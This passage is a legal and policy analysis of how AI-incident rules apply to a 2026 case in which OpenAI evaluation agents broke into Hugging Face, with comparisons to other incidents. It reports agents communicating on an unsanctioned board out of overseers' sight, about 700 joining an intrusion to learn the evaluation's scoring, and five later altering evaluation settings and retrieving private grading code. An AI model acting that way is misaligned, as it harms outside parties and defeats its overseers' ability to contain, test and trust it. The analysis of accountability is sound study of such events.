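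In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent AI evaluator, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation, not stealing the answers.

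OpenAI built the model, ran the agents, set up the test and was supposed to contain it. Hugging Face was harmed. This chain has no scammer and no outside customer, but it is hard to say which thing was the AI system.

| Boundary | What it explains | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | What a single agent read, decided and did | No single agent made the difference |
| The roughly 1,200 that communicated | How the agents cooperated | About 500 of them did not join the attack, and nobody designed the group as a system |
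| The evaluation with its infrastructure | Why the agents could communicate and what they were trying to learn | It includes ordinary software and decisions by staff, so it needs a limit |

The single agent easily meets the EU definition, but it fails the but-for test. Suppose 100 agents would have been enough for the break-in. With 700 taking part, an investigator could remove any one of them, or any 600, and the attack would still succeed. Each agent would therefore seem harmless, although together they carried out the whole attack. As with the applicant who had two wrong credit scores, the remedy is to remove all the sufficient causes at once.

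The group of 1,200 agents looks like a better unit, but membership would depend on having used the message board. An agent that posted something useful and stayed out of the attack may have contributed more than one that joined late, and an agent that only read the board may have contributed nothing. Nobody assembled the group, either. This is a case of open texture, because even a full record of the messages wouldn't settle whether the agents had become one system.

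That question doesn't arise for the evaluation, because OpenAI assembled it. The company chose the model, the number of copies, the tools, the isolation and the scoring, which is the kind of decisive influence that the EU's Court of Justice found in Uber's case. METR's account of what the agents were after is another reason to put the scoring inside the boundary. Of the staff decisions and other conditions, only those that someone could have changed belong inside. Hugging Face's own platform stays a separate link because it was a target that OpenAI didn't control.

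An event later that month supports the wide boundary. According to OpenAI's account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in the newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026), on 19 July five agents built on other agents' work to get into OpenAI's research computers, where they changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. An investigator who examined only those five would miss that much of their ability came from others.

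The boundary is not very important for reporting, because Article 55 applies to models, whether one copy or 1,200 took part. A serious cybersecurity breach counts even if nobody loses money. Timing is a harder question, because the AI Act does not apply to research and testing before a company places a model or system on the market. If the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had already released in the EU, a report was probably due. If they ran on an unreleased one, OpenAI could argue that the episode was testing. That argument is much weaker for a break-in at another company than for work inside a laboratory, but the exclusion was not written with escapes in mind.

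SB 53 raises a similar problem. No one was killed or injured, so the only possible ground is deception of the developer. The law excludes deception in an evaluation designed to provoke it. A cybersecurity evaluation is meant to provoke hacking, but not hacking of an outside company or deception of the people running the test, so the exclusion should not protect OpenAI merely because a test was under way. The state would still have to show deception and a materially increased catastrophic risk. Using an unsanctioned board is not necessarily deceptive, but changing evaluation settings comes closer.

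Atherton and McGregor's version 2 adds vocabulary for AI agent systems, so editors can list a suitable class in the implicated-systems field alongside the model and Hugging Face. OpenAI would be both developer and deployer. The break-in is one incident, not 700. The events of 19 July could have their own related record because they happened on a separate date and affected OpenAI itself. CSET's direct link is also present because the agents' actions were the intrusion.

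Hugging Face couldn't claim under the product liability directive, because it is a company and because a test inside OpenAI was not a product on the market. California, however, has sued OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026) that the state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has tested that allegation yet. AB 316 stops OpenAI from blaming the agents, but OpenAI can still dispute that the attack was foreseeable.

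### The four incidents against each test

The table treats Wrong Number as though it had reached victims in the EU and California and applies the new product liability directive as though it had already been in force. A dagger (†) marks an answer that rests on undisclosed facts.

| Test | Wrong Number | Grok on X | Binance | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU definition of an AI system | ChatGPT: yes | Grok: yes; X's recommender is a second system | Internal tool: probably† | Each agent: yes; the group: unsettled |
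| EU report due | Probably not | Under Article 55, if the image model posed systemic risk† | Under Article 55, if such a model was inside the tool and contributed† | Probably, if the model was already on the EU market |
| California report due | No | No | Probably not† | Arguable |
| AI Incident Database | Yes, if the AI text made a difference, as it plausibly did† | Yes | Only if the theft depended on the tool† | Yes |
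| CSET's AI harm | Maybe† | Yes | Maybe† | Yes |
| EU product liability | Not for the lost deposit | Only for harm such as medically recognised psychological injury | No | No |

**Grok in the EU and in California.** The EU counts large-scale breaches of fundamental rights as serious incidents, but California's definition of a reportable incident has no such category. Thousands of sexualised images can therefore be a serious incident under EU rules without being reportable in California.

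**Binance and the $1 billion threshold.** California applies its threshold to what a frontier model did without meaningful human oversight, so the answer there depends on how far the tool acted by itself. The EU has no such condition, so an incident in which a model only helped human thieves could still be reportable there, depending on whose model was inside the tool.

**Wrong Number and Grok under Article 55.** Both incidents harmed many people a little at a time or out of public view. The EU assesses property loss for each victim but considers the scale of interference with fundamental rights, so small thefts don't add up across victims, while violations of privacy and dignity can.

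CSET requires a direct link between the AI and the harm, but the database does not. They give the same result for Grok and Hugging Face because the AI itself produced the image or carried out the intrusion. They can differ on Wrong Number and Binance, where people acted between the AI's output and the loss.

Compensation under the product liability directive depends on who suffered the loss and what kind of loss it was. Binance had the largest loss of the four incidents, but neither it nor Hugging Face can claim because both are companies. Someone whose photograph Grok altered might recover the cost of therapy.
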